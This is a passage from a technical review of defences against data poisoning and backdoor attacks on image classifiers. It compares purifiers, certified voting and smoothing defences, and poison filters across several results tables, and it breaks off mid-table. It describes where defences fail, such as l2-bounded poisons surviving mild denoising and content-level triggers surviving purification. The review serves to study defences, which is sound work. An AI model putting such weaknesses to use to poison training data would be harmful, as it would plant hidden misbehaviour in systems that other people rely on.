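PureVQ-GAN reached 94.6% accuracy under Narcissus but only 92.8% under gradient matching, with the same kind of classifier and the same poison budget. The higher figure needs an explanation, because both versions of PureGen had nearly the same accuracy under the two attacks. Branch and colleagues also report about 92% for a medium-sized purifier and only marginal gains from larger ones, which fits the lower figure better.

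#### Cleaning the test images

PureGen cleans only the training set, whereas Branch and colleagues also prescribe cleaning each test image before classification. Their Narcissus result is therefore hard to compare with the others. The purifier may remove the trigger from the test image, so a classifier that learned the trigger during training could still pass the test.

The purifier protects users either way as long as it stays in place. But if someone deploys the classifier without it, the trigger might work. A test on uncleaned images would settle the question, but Branch and colleagues do not report one. This is less of a problem for single-image attacks, because the target carries no trigger to remove.

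### Why JPEG does so well

On these tests, the computationally intensive purifiers have almost no advantage over standard JPEG compression. Two of 100 gradient-matching attacks succeeded against JPEG at quality 75 and one succeeded against energy-based PureGen, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was 92.7% with JPEG and 93.0% with PureGen. Under the Narcissus attack, both had an accuracy of 92.9%.

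Almost any loss of fine detail evidently disrupts the perturbations in these tests. A score near zero on this table is therefore weak evidence that a new purifier works well, and the purifier should also have to beat JPEG on a harder test.

The result also matters for judging the attacks, because a website or the program that collects the images may compress poisons again after an attacker posts them online. Dziugaite and colleagues noted in 2016 that nearly all image classification datasets consisted of JPEG files. Light compression gives less protection. At quality 85, Narcissus succeeded 5.8% of the time on average and 43% of the time for one class.

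The differences between the methods are clearer on harder tests. The table again gives attack success and clean accuracy in per cent. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Test | No defence | JPEG | PureGen, energy-based | PureGen, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus on CINIC-10, 1% poisoned | 62 / 86 | 19 / 81 | 8 / 82 | 5 / 79 |
| Gradient matching on Tiny ImageNet, 0.25% poisoned | 26 / 65 | 10 / 60 | 2 / 63 | 0 / 51 |
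| White-box Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-100, 1% poisoned, final layer only | 98 / 70 | 8 / 50 | 6 / 65 | 9 / 55 |
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10, ε = 16, 1% poisoned | 84 / 94 | 12 / 88 | 7 / 86 | 5 / 86 |
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10, ε = 8, 10% poisoned | 96 / 85 | 17 / 85 | 52 / 86 | 6 / 86 |
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10, ε = 16, 10% poisoned | 99 / 85 | 79 / 80 | 78 / 79 | 69 / 84 |

On CINIC-10, the trigger still worked on an average of 19% of images after JPEG compression, but for one class it worked on 92%. Bhat and colleagues had reused the quality setting from CIFAR-10, and stronger compression might have helped. In the Bullseye Polytope test, JPEG stopped about as many attacks as PureGen but reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 for PureGen's energy-based version.

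The energy-based version keeps images closer to the originals, which preserves accuracy but leaves more of a strong perturbation. The diffusion version removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the image's detail. When the attacker poisoned an entire class (10% of CIFAR-10) at ε = 8, the energy-based version did much worse than JPEG.

Alternating short runs of the two versions cut that attack's success rate to 4%. With the same budget at ε = 16, the trigger still worked 54% of the time against this combination. Bhat and colleagues chose its settings by searching for what worked against Narcissus, so the combination might do less well against an unfamiliar attack.

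All of these Narcissus results use the same trigger strength in training and testing. The original attack can also amplify the trigger at test time, but Bhat and colleagues left this option out.

### Purifiers trained on poisoned or unrelated images

Like AVATAR, PureGen needs images to train its purifier. For the CIFAR-10 tests, Bhat and colleagues trained it on 70,000 images from the ImageNet portion of CINIC-10. They also tried much less suitable data.

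A public diffusion model trained on butterflies reduced Narcissus to 1.7%, with 87.8% accuracy. One trained on anime pictures reduced it to 1.5%, with 90.9% accuracy, about as good as the purpose-built model. So a purifier can work without being trained on the classes it cleans. Much of its effect may come from general smoothing, which would also help explain why JPEG compression is so competitive. Accuracy still depended on the purifier's training data, especially for the diffusion version.

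Bhat and colleagues also trained purifiers on images that all carried Narcissus triggers. The success rate of Narcissus attacks at ε = 8 stayed below 2%. With the diffusion purifier, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 89.0% when the purifier's training images carried perturbations of 8 steps, and to 88.0% with 16 steps. With the energy-based purifier, accuracy fell by less than one point. That purifier failed only when both its training images and the attack used an ε of 16, where the attack's success rate rose from 9% to 18%, probably because the model had learned to treat the trigger as a normal part of an image.

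Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the same poisoned CIFAR-10 set it was meant to clean. They describe this as PureGen's training procedure, but PureGen's main results used separate data. The PureVQ-GAN test is therefore more demanding in one respect, because the defender uses no other images. But only 1% of the training images were poisoned, so the purifier learned mostly from clean ones.

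### Cost

JPEG compression adds almost no training time. Training one classifier took about an hour on the processor that Bhat and colleagues used. Cleaning CIFAR-10 took another 15 minutes with the energy-based version and 70 minutes with the diffusion version. Training with friendly noise took more than three hours in total.

The defender can clean a dataset once and train many classifiers on it, so the cleaning time is negligible when spread over 100 classifiers. However, these times exclude the time needed to train the purifier, which Bhat and colleagues describe as substantial. Using a public diffusion model would avoid this training, but the defender would have to trust whoever trained that model.

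Branch and colleagues state that PureVQ-GAN is over 50 times faster than iterative purifiers, but they publish no timings. Using one pass instead of 75 or 150 steps should save a lot of time, but their main model has 300 million parameters, so each pass may still need a lot of compute. Cleaning test images also adds a pass to every prediction.

### Large patches and changes to image content

Purification works by removing fine detail, including faint perturbations, while keeping what makes a picture recognisable. A large visible patch remains when the fine detail is removed. Bhat and colleagues illustrate this with a Narcissus trigger at ε = 64. The energy-based version preserved the picture but had difficulty removing the trigger, while the diffusion version removed more of the trigger but damaged the picture.

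Small patches may be easier to remove. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) clean test images by blurring them and then rebuilding them with a text-to-image model, guided by tags such as "church" and "tower" that another network extracts from the image. They report that this reliably removes triggers, but their patches covered only 2 by 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 by 9 on images of 256 by 256. Both are less than half a percent of the image, so the result is weak evidence about large patches.

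An attacker can also use meaningful content as the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* gives accessories, background objects and colour shifts as examples, and notes that defences that look for local or low-level irregularities often fail against them. A purifier should keep a pair of sunglasses in a portrait, because removing real objects would ruin the training data, so it will also keep the sunglasses when they are the trigger. Tags like those in SemPurify might even help the purifier restore the trigger.

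Content-level triggers can be less obvious than sunglasses. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study an attack on developers who enlarge a small training set with AI-generated variations of its images. The attacker changes the image generator's internal representation partway through generation, and the remaining steps blend the change into the picture. Twenty people who tried to pick out the one poisoned image in each group of five did no better than chance.

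Xiang and colleagues then cleaned the data with DataElixir, a diffusion-based purifier. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 78% on a small subset of CIFAR-10, from 72% to 51% on a subset of ImageNet, and from 98% to 82% on photographs of celebrities. The attacker poisoned 20% of one class and used a surrogate of the same design as the victim's network, which are strong advantages. Xiang and colleagues did not test JPEG, PureGen or PureVQ-GAN. Still, the trigger came from a diffusion model, so purification with another diffusion model may well preserve it as natural image content.

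## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A *certificate* is a proof, for one test image, that no poisoning up to a stated size can change the prediction. Some certificates measure size by the number of training images the attacker adds or removes, and others by the total change to the pixels of the whole training set. By either measure, the attacks in the usual experiments are far larger than existing certificates can cover.

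### Voting among separately trained models

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi split the training set into $k$ separate parts and train one model on each. Each model predicts a class for the test image, and the final output is the class predicted most often. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$, and $n_{c'}$ the number for another class $c'$. The prediction cannot change if the attacker adds or removes at most $\rho$ images, where

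$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof is short:

1. The sum of an image's pixel values determines which part it belongs to. Adding or removing an image therefore changes one part and leaves the others exactly as they were.
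2. Training is deterministic, because the defender sorts the images in each part and fixes the random seeds. An unchanged part always produces the same model, so $r$ additions and removals change at most $r$ models.
3. At worst, each changed model switches its vote from $c$ to $c'$. The winner then has at least $n_c-r$ votes and the other class at most $n_{c'}+r$, so the lead shrinks by at most $2r$.
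4. Class $c$ still wins if $n_c-r\ge n_{c'}+r+\mathbb 1[c'<c]$. This holds for every $c'$ when $r\le\rho$.

Suppose a defender splits CIFAR-10 among 250 models, giving each about 200 images. For one photograph, 150 models vote "ship", 70 vote "frog" and 30 vote for other classes. If the attacker adds 39 poisons, the worst possible result is 111 to 109, and "ship" still wins. With 40, the vote could be tied at 110 each.

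The certificate is weaker against an attacker who alters existing images, as attackers do in most experiments. Altering an image counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may put the new version in another. The 39 changes therefore cover only 19 altered images. A defender could avoid the double counting by assigning images to parts by something the attacker cannot change, such as the web address, so that a new picture at an old address stays in the same part.

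The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 500 altered images, which count as 1,000 changes. Even if all 250 models agreed, the certificate would cover only 125 changes. Covering 1,000 would require at least 2,000 models, all in agreement and each trained on about 25 images.

Models trained on so few images are inaccurate. With 50 models, Levine and Feizi reached 70% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified against nine changes. With 250 models, clean accuracy fell to 56%, and half of the images were certified against only five changes. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 45%, so fewer than half of the images could be both correctly classified and certified. The method does much better on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from few examples. An ensemble of 1,200 models, each trained on about 50 digits, had 96% accuracy, and half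 of the test images were certified against 448 changes.

The defender can compute the certificate without a clean dataset. If the vote on a possibly poisoned dataset is 150 to 70, every dataset within 39 changes of it gives the same prediction, including the clean one if it is that close. In that case, the certificate shows that the poisoning did not cause the prediction, but not that the prediction is correct.

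Voting can also protect against trigger attacks, because the proof applies to any fixed test image, including one that carries a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection assumes the trigger would fail against models trained on clean data. That assumption is less likely to hold for Narcissus, whose trigger is designed to look like evidence for the attacker's class.

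### Getting a larger certificate from the same data

The proof assumes that every poison takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. But some of the models a poison reaches may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by changing those.

Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), uses this fact. It splits the data into $kd$ small parts and gives each part to $d$ of $kd$ models. Each model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data, and each poisoned image reaches $1/k$ of the models.

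Suppose a poison reaches 16 models, of which ten vote "ship", four "frog" and two something else. If all 16 switch to "frog", "ship" loses ten votes and "frog" gains 12, so the lead drops by 22. The original proof uses a worst-case drop of 32. The new certificate adds up the drops in the lead for the parts where poisons would do the most damage.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the vote, adding a second round between the two classes with the most votes. Each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so models that voted for another class in the first round also affect the result.

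In the ship example, suppose that 24 of the 30 remaining models score "ship" above "frog". The second round is then 174 to 76, and the attacker needs 49 changes to produce a tie, compared with 40 before. The attacker could also try to eliminate "ship" in the first round or bring a different opponent into the second. The certificate therefore calculates a minimum number of changes for each route and uses the lowest.

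The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classifies correctly and certifies. "Boosted" voting trains 16 models on each part, with different random seeds, and averages their scores. Finite Aggregation also uses $d=16$, so every other row requires 16 times as many models as the first.

| Method | 50 parts, 10 changes | 50 parts, 20 changes | 250 parts, 20 changes | 250 parts, 50 changes |
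|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 46.4 | 19.4 | 34.0 | 13.6 |
| Finite Aggregation | 48.9 | 19.9 | 37.6 | 15.8 |
| Finite Aggregation with Run-Off Election | 51.2 | 22.1 | 40.7 | 20.5 |
| Boosted voting with Run-Off Election | 52.7 | 27.5 | 39.5 | 19.8 |

The improvements are small compared with the gap between the guarantees and actual attacks. At 50 changes, or 25 altered images, the best method certifies about a fifth of the test images. Training Finite Aggregation with 250 parts took about 47 hours on one graphics processor, compared with three hours for the original method. Run-Off Election can use the original 250 models without extra training, although it slightly lowers clean accuracy.

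Rezaei and colleagues report a much higher figure for boosted voting with 50 parts and 32 models per part, which certified 47.6% of test images against 20 changes. The 27-point improvement in their abstract comes from this result, which is hard to explain. A certificate for 20 changes requires at least 45 of the 50 votes in the second round. Going from 16 to 32 models per part raised the certified share by 20 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than half a point on traffic signs.

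Better voting rules may not close the gap. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the number of poisons any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of that limit, provided the defender uses the learning method that needs the least data. Large gains would then have to come from models that learn from fewer images.

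The ensembles can still stop attacks that exceed their certificates. In their 2024 paper on diffusion denoising, Hong and colleagues tested Run-Off Election with 250 models against Witches' Brew with 500 poisons. The attack succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 65% without a defence. But clean accuracy was only 70%, so some of the successes against the ensemble may have been ordinary mistakes.

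### Guarantees based on the age of the data

A guarantee that holds only up to a fixed number of poisons is of little use if the attacker can keep posting more. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead limits the attack's *earliness* (how long before the end of data collection it began) and *duration* (the time between the first and last poison). Within those limits, the attacker may add or remove any number of examples.

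One defence trains a new model each month on recent data and takes a vote among the latest models. Suppose that 24 models vote, each trained on a single month's data, and that the attack began eight months ago. Only the newest eight models can have been trained on poisoned data. If the other 16 vote 13 to 3 for a class, that class wins by at least 13 to 11, even if all eight newer models vote for the runner-up.

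A limit on duration gives a weaker guarantee than the same limit on earliness. An eight-month attack could have happened at any time, so the proof must hold for the eight months in which it would do the most harm. If each model trains on several months of data, one poisoned month also affects several models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on news headlines, not images. They used 191,939 HuffPost headlines in 41 categories, which an ordinary classifier labelled with 54% accuracy. With 24 one-month models, they certified a sizeable share of the predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months, and accuracy fell only slightly. A company that already retrains every month can reuse its older models, so the method requires little extra work.

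The guarantee depends on dates that the attacker cannot forge. The picture at an old web address can change, so the defender must record when each picture first appeared, not when the address did. The method also needs a steady supply of new data, but many labelled image datasets are collected only once. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certificates for a related case where the attacker watches the model learn from incoming data and adjusts the poisons.

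### Limiting the total change to the training set

Voting certificates cover attackers who can replace an image with anything, which is more freedom than a clean-label attacker has. Hong and colleagues instead use their diffusion defence to certify predictions against small changes to any number of images.

The proof adapts *randomised smoothing*, a method for protecting a trained classifier from altered test images. In the original method, the defender makes many copies of the test image, adds different random noise to each and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the answer hardly ever changes under heavy noise, an attacker cannot change the most common answer by making a much smaller change to the image.

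To move the method to the training set, treat all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as one list of 153.6 million colour values. The defender adds noise to the entire list, denoises it, trains a model and classifies the unaltered test image. Repeating this with new noise gives many models, and the most common prediction wins. If a class wins with probability $p$, no poisoning can change the majority prediction as long as its total size is below

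$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of the poisoning is its ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

The formula comes from asking how much a shift in the data can affect the vote. Poisoning moves the centre of the noise by some distance $r$, but the old and new noise distributions still overlap. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the shift separates the noisy datasets that lead to the winning class from the rest. The probability of that class then falls from $p$ to

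$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument works for any procedure that turns noisy data into a label, so the procedure can include denoising and a full training run. The denoising is there to keep the models accurate.

The defender can only estimate $p$, by training many models, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than with certainty, as a voting certificate does. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models at about 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one processor. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with the least noise to 58% with the most.

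#### How far the certificate is from real attacks

With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes each of them by 16 steps out of 255, the length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072\times(16/255)^2}\approx 3.5$$

The change to a single poison can therefore be about six times as long as the radius. For 500 such poisons, the total length is $\sqrt{500}\times3.5\approx78$, which is more than 130 times the radius. The radius is only large enough to cover a one-step change to every value in about seven images.

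These figures assume that colour values run from 0 to 1, the scale Hong and colleagues use to convert perturbation bounds into lengths. Their diffusion model uses a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles the length of every change, and they do not specify which scale the radius uses. If the radius is on the diffusion model's scale, the gap is twice as large.

They also say their guarantee covers changes of 2 steps. But they define the radius over the whole dataset, so this can be true for one fully altered image but not for 500.

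Training more models would not help much. Even if 10,000 models all agreed, the radius at σ = 0.25 would be only about 0.8 at 99.9% confidence. To cover the 500 poisons, σ would have to be about 24, and noise that strong would make images with values from 0 to 1 unrecognisable.

The same technique is more useful for test images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5. That radius is close to the one above, but it limits the change to a single image, whereas the poisoning radius limits the combined change to the whole training set.

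Hong and colleagues claim no guarantee against trigger attacks, because those attacks also change the test image. But the argument for voting seems to apply to trigger attacks too. If the models would classify the triggered image correctly after training on clean data, a small enough change to the training set should not alter the majority vote.

#### Weak attacks or a loose proof

The defence works far better in experiments than its certificate guarantees. At σ = 0.25, it cut the success rate of Witches' Brew from 65% to 3%, although the attack was far outside the certified radius. Hong and colleagues note that this gap is small for defences against altered test images. If a defender can certify 50% accuracy, a real attack might reduce accuracy to 55%.

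They offer two explanations. Current attacks may be much weaker than the best possible attack with the same perturbation bound, or the certificate may be loose, in which case a better proof could cover larger changes.

The tests may overstate the defence's protection, and the proof may understate it. The tests used standard attacks, whose designers did not try to make the poisons survive denoising, so the results are little evidence of how the defence would perform against the strongest possible attack. The proof has to hold for any procedure, including one in which a tiny change in the worst direction flips the result, and ordinary training may never be that sensitive. The proof also allows the attacker to alter all 50,000 images, while a real attacker controls perhaps 500, and it does not account for the perturbations that denoising removes.

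A stronger attack or a tighter proof would narrow the gap. Until then, the certificate guarantees almost no protection against attacks of the usual size, and the evidence for the defence is experimental.

### Newer certificates

Recent methods aim to tighten the proofs by analysing the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight that contains every value it could take under the permitted poisoning, and updates these ranges after each training step. If every network within the final ranges gives the same prediction, such poisoning cannot change it. The method can handle small perturbations as well as added or removed images, and does not require an ensemble.

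The ranges widen as training continues. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that the ranges can become too wide to prove anything after a few steps, especially with more than two classes. They add that researchers had tested the approach only on small, simple networks.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) writes the training process as equations and constraints, which a solver searches for a successful attack. If there is none, the prediction is safe. An exact method like this could show whether the attacks are weak or the proofs loose, at least for small models. But exact searches quickly become impractical. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier exact search, for attacks that change labels, could handle only a few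 hundred training examples.

Their own method improves the voting certificate by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one poison can flip a model's vote. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, it proved that an ensemble of ten models could withstand up to 26.5% more changed labels than the older certificate could prove with 1,000 models. The method covers only changed labels, so it does not protect against clean-label poisoning, and the main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks. Still, it suggests that much of the accuracy lost by splitting the data into hundreds of parts may be avoidable.

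*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) takes a different approach to the same problem, for networks that classify connected items such as research papers linked by citations. With 100 parts, accuracy fell to just over 20%. Training the models on additional labels that they had predicted themselves raised accuracy to between 70% and 80% in most cases and also strengthened the certificates.

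## Which single-image attacks survive the defences

Two studies have tested several defences against the same single-image attacks. Han and colleagues compared five filters in 2026, and Hong and colleagues compared diffusion denoising with five other defences in 2024. Each group had developed one of the defences it tested.

### Five filters, three attacks

Han and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting, altering 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in each. For feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, the victim used transfer learning and the attacker knew the pretrained network. For gradient matching (Witches' Brew), the victim trained from scratch and the attacker knew only the network's design and the training procedure. The table gives attack success in per cent for ε values of 8, 16 and 22.

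| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 15 / 25 / 35 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 25 / 35 | 5 / 5 / 20 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100 / 100 / 95 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 10 | 10 / 15 / 0 | 25 / 35 / 40 | 45 / 70 / 25 |
| Gradient matching | 75 / 95 / 100 | 0 to 5 | 10 / 10 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 5 | 20 / 40 / 60 | 10 / 15 / 15 |

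SAGE did best, but it was the only filter that started with two confirmed poisons. Meta-Sift, which was designed to find clean images rather than poisons, did worst overall and had no effect on feature collision.

Each setting had 20 trials, so small differences in the table mean little. Xu and colleagues found that gradient matching works far better on some targets than on others, so another 20 targets could give different rates.

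The next table shows how many of the 500 poisons each filter found and, after the slash, how many images it removed in total. Meta-Sift always removed 1,000 images. Han and colleagues do not report these counts for Confusion Training.

| Attack | ε | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 490 / 995 | 34 / 221 | 388 / 9,192 | 37 |
| | 16 | 497 / 769 | 85 / 273 | 454 / 9,190 | 42 |
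| | 22 | 496 / 831 | 115 / 303 | 374 / 9,196 | 30 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 500 / 847 | 65 / 252 | 448 / 9,243 | 70 |
| | 16 | 496 / 832 | 176 / 363 | 481 / 9,237 | 84 |
| | 22 | 500 / 858 | 219 / 406 | 427 / 9,290 | 105 |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 482 / 844 | 19 / 205 | 58 / 19,405 | 24 |
| | 16 | 480 / 897 | 39 / 225 | 60 / 20,174 | 51 |
| | 22 | 496 / 827 | 56 / 242 | 57 / 20,002 | 59 |

EPIC works much better in transfer learning than in from-scratch training. In transfer learning it found at least three quarters of the poisons and discarded 18% of the training set, with no loss of accuracy. In from-scratch training it discarded twice as many images but missed nearly nine tenths of the poisons.

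Deep k-NN stopped most Bullseye Polytope attacks, although it missed more than half of the poisons. This fits a result from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, where the attack succeeded only with around 90% of its poisons. The number of poisons Deep k-NN found also varied a lot between trials. At an ε of 8, it found 65 on average, with a standard deviation of 53, so it probably found almost none in some trials.

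In transfer learning, Deep k-NN and EPIC kept accuracy within about one percentage point of the undefended 94.6%. SAGE lowered it by up to two points and Meta-Sift by two to three. Every filter lowered accuracy much more in from-scratch training, for unclear reasons.

#### Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet

Han and colleagues also tested Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet with 250 poisons, an ε of 8 and a VGG-16 network trained from scratch. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 30% of trials.

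| Defence | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 61.5 |
| SAGE | 10 | 61.7 |
| Deep k-NN | 20 | 55.8 |
| Confusion Training | 25 | 60.3 |
| EPIC | 30 | 55.7 |
| Meta-Sift | 50 | 58.7 |

None of the five filters clearly reduced the attack's success. SAGE lowered it from 30% to 10%, but with 20 trials that is a difference of only four attacks, which could be chance. SAGE found only 126 of the 250 poisons here, whereas it found nearly all the poisons on CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues had trained its feature extractor on CIFAR-100, whose images are smaller than the ones here and more like CIFAR-10's.

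#### Deep k-NN when the fine-tuning set is small

Many developers fine-tune on hundreds of images rather than 50,000. Aghakhani and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on a fine-tuning set of 500 images, against poisons made on surrogate networks. With five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence, 20.5% when Deep k-NN compared each image with its nearest neighbour, and never when it used ten neighbours. With ten poisons, the attack succeeded 57.8% of the time without a defence, 26.5% with ten neighbours, and almost never with 22.

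This agrees with the rule that the neighbourhood should contain more than twice as many images as there are poisons. The filter removed 5% to 6% of the fine-tuning set, mostly clean images. Convex Polytope was easier to stop. With five poisons, one neighbour was enough to reduce its success from 37.3% to 6.8%.

The simpler filter that removes the images farthest from the centre of their class failed against larger attacks. With 25 poisons, removing 40% of the fine-tuning set lowered Bullseye Polytope's success only from 75% to 70%. As the filter removed clean images, the remaining poisons made up a larger share of the data.

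### Denoising and its competitors

Hong and colleagues ran each attack on 100 targets. They used an ε of 16 and let the attacker alter 500 CIFAR-10 images.

In transfer learning, denoising with σ = 0.1, the weakest noise tested, reduced Bullseye Polytope's success from 100% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3%. The defence also reduced the success of feature collision and Convex Polytope to zero.

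They repeated the attacks with an *ℓ2 bound*, which limits the total length of the change to an image instead of the change to each colour value. An attacker could then change a tenth of the values by about 51 steps each and leave the rest alone, instead of changing every value by 16 steps. Such a change is harder to remove, but may be easier to see.

The ℓ2 bound made little difference in transfer learning. At σ = 0.1, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 4% of trials, and at σ = 0.25 it never succeeded. The bound made a large difference in from-scratch training, as the next table shows. Each cell gives attack success and then clean accuracy, in per cent. Sleeper Agent is a trigger attack, so its rates are for target images that carry the trigger.

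| Attack | Bound | Attacker knows the network's design | No denoising | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | Per pixel | Yes | 65 / 92.3 | 9 / 86.5 | 3 / 71.9 | 9 / 46.0 |
| Witches' Brew | ℓ2 | Yes | 71 / 92.2 | 54 / 86.4 | 10 / 72.3 | 11 / 46.7 |
| Witches' Brew | Per pixel | No | 33.5 / 90.0 | 3.5 / 85.8 | 2.5 / 75.5 | 6 / 58.8 |
| Witches' Brew | ℓ2 | No | 45.5 / 90.1 | 28 / 85.9 | 4 / 75.5 | 7 / 58.8 |
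| Sleeper Agent | Per pixel | Yes | 35 / 92.4 | 17 / 86.1 | 8 / 73.0 | 9.5 / 47.0 |
| Sleeper Agent | ℓ2 | Yes | 40.5 / 92.4 | 66.5 / 84.4 | 19.5 / 71.8 | 13 / 46.8 |
| Sleeper Agent | Per pixel | No | 18.5 / 90.0 | 11.5 / 85.6 | 7 / 75.5 | 8 / 58.8 |
| Sleeper Agent | ℓ2 | No | 39.5 / 90.0 | 44.5 / 85.0 | 14.5 / 75.1 | 9.5 / 58.6 |

Mild denoising stopped most Witches' Brew attacks under the per-pixel bound, but the ℓ2 version still succeeded 54% of the time. Raising σ to 0.25 stopped most of the ℓ2 attacks too, but lowered accuracy to about 72%, which few developers would accept on CIFAR-10.

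Some of the remaining successes are ordinary mistakes. At 72% accuracy, about 3% of targets would get the attacker's label by chance, and Witches' Brew has the same success rate under the per-pixel bound at σ = 0.25. The success rate under the ℓ2 bound is 10%, so a few of those attacks may still have worked.

Sleeper Agent's success under the ℓ2 bound rose from 40.5% to 66.5% after mild denoising. The increase is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A defender who picks a weak setting to protect accuracy could therefore end up worse off than with no defence. Hong and colleagues do not discuss the increase. One possible explanation is that mild denoising removes fine detail that the network would otherwise use to recognise the class but leaves larger, more concentrated perturbations in place, so the network may rely on those perturbations more.

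In June 2025 the researchers revised the study as *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024). Its abstract reports attack success rates of 0% to 16% under both bounds, with a negligible loss of accuracy. The 2024 results support this for transfer learning on CIFAR-10, but for training from scratch, no setting combined attack success rates that low with a negligible loss of accuracy.

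#### The comparison with other defences

The next table compares the defences under the per-pixel bound, again with attack success first and clean accuracy second. Denoising uses σ = 0.1.

| Defence | Bullseye Polytope, transfer learning | Witches' Brew, from scratch | Sleeper Agent, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 93.5 | 65 / 92.3 | 35 / 92.4 |
| Diffusion denoising | 0 / 93.3 | 9 / 86.5 | 17 / 86.1 |
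| Friendly noise | 10 / 90.2 | 8 / 87.6 | 14 / 87.4 |
| DP-SGD | 7 / 93.9 | 4 / 76.0 | 5 / 74.8 |
| Adversarial training | 96 / 90.3 | 2 / 66.5 | 6 / 69.0 |
| Run-Off Election | – | 10 / 70.2 | 12 / 68.6 |
| Deep k-NN | 25 / 93.7 | 3 / 86.3 | – |

Hong and colleagues conclude that denoising reduces attack success the most and preserves accuracy best. Against Bullseye Polytope, denoising did reduce attack success the most, but DP-SGD and Deep k-NN had slightly higher accuracy. Against both attacks in from-scratch training, friendly noise had slightly lower attack success than denoising and about one point higher accuracy. The differences in attack success are well within the margin of error, so the two defences seem to have done about equally well. DP-SGD and adversarial training stopped more attacks but lost 16 to 26 points of accuracy.

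Adversarial training hardly affected Bullseye Polytope, at 96%, yet nearly eliminated Witches' Brew. Hong and colleagues suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so adversarial training adds little to them. That doesn't explain why the defence worked against Witches' Brew, whose poisons also carry adversarial perturbations. The training setting may explain the difference. If adversarial training begins only at fine-tuning, the network still starts with the features the attacker used to design the poisons, whereas a network trained adversarially from the start never develops them.

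The 25% figure for Deep k-NN against Bullseye Polytope may understate how well the filter works. Hong and colleagues compared each image with 500 neighbours, although there were 500 poisons. Peri and colleagues' advice would call for 5,000 to 10,000 neighbours in a dataset of this size. However, Han and colleagues used 5,000, the number of images per class in CIFAR-10, and found only 65 to 219 poisons, compared with Hong and colleagues' 431. Differences between the pretrained networks could explain this, but neither study examines that possibility.

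### An accuracy loss that filtering cannot explain

In both comparisons, gradient matching almost always failed against Deep k-NN, even though the defence missed around nine tenths of the poisons or more. Deep k-NN should do badly at detecting these poisons because they have ordinary features, and Geiping and colleagues found that filters of this kind did little better than random guessing.

| Test of Deep k-NN against gradient matching | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
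|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, ε = 8 | 205 | 19 | 75 → 10 | 94.9 → 89.7 |
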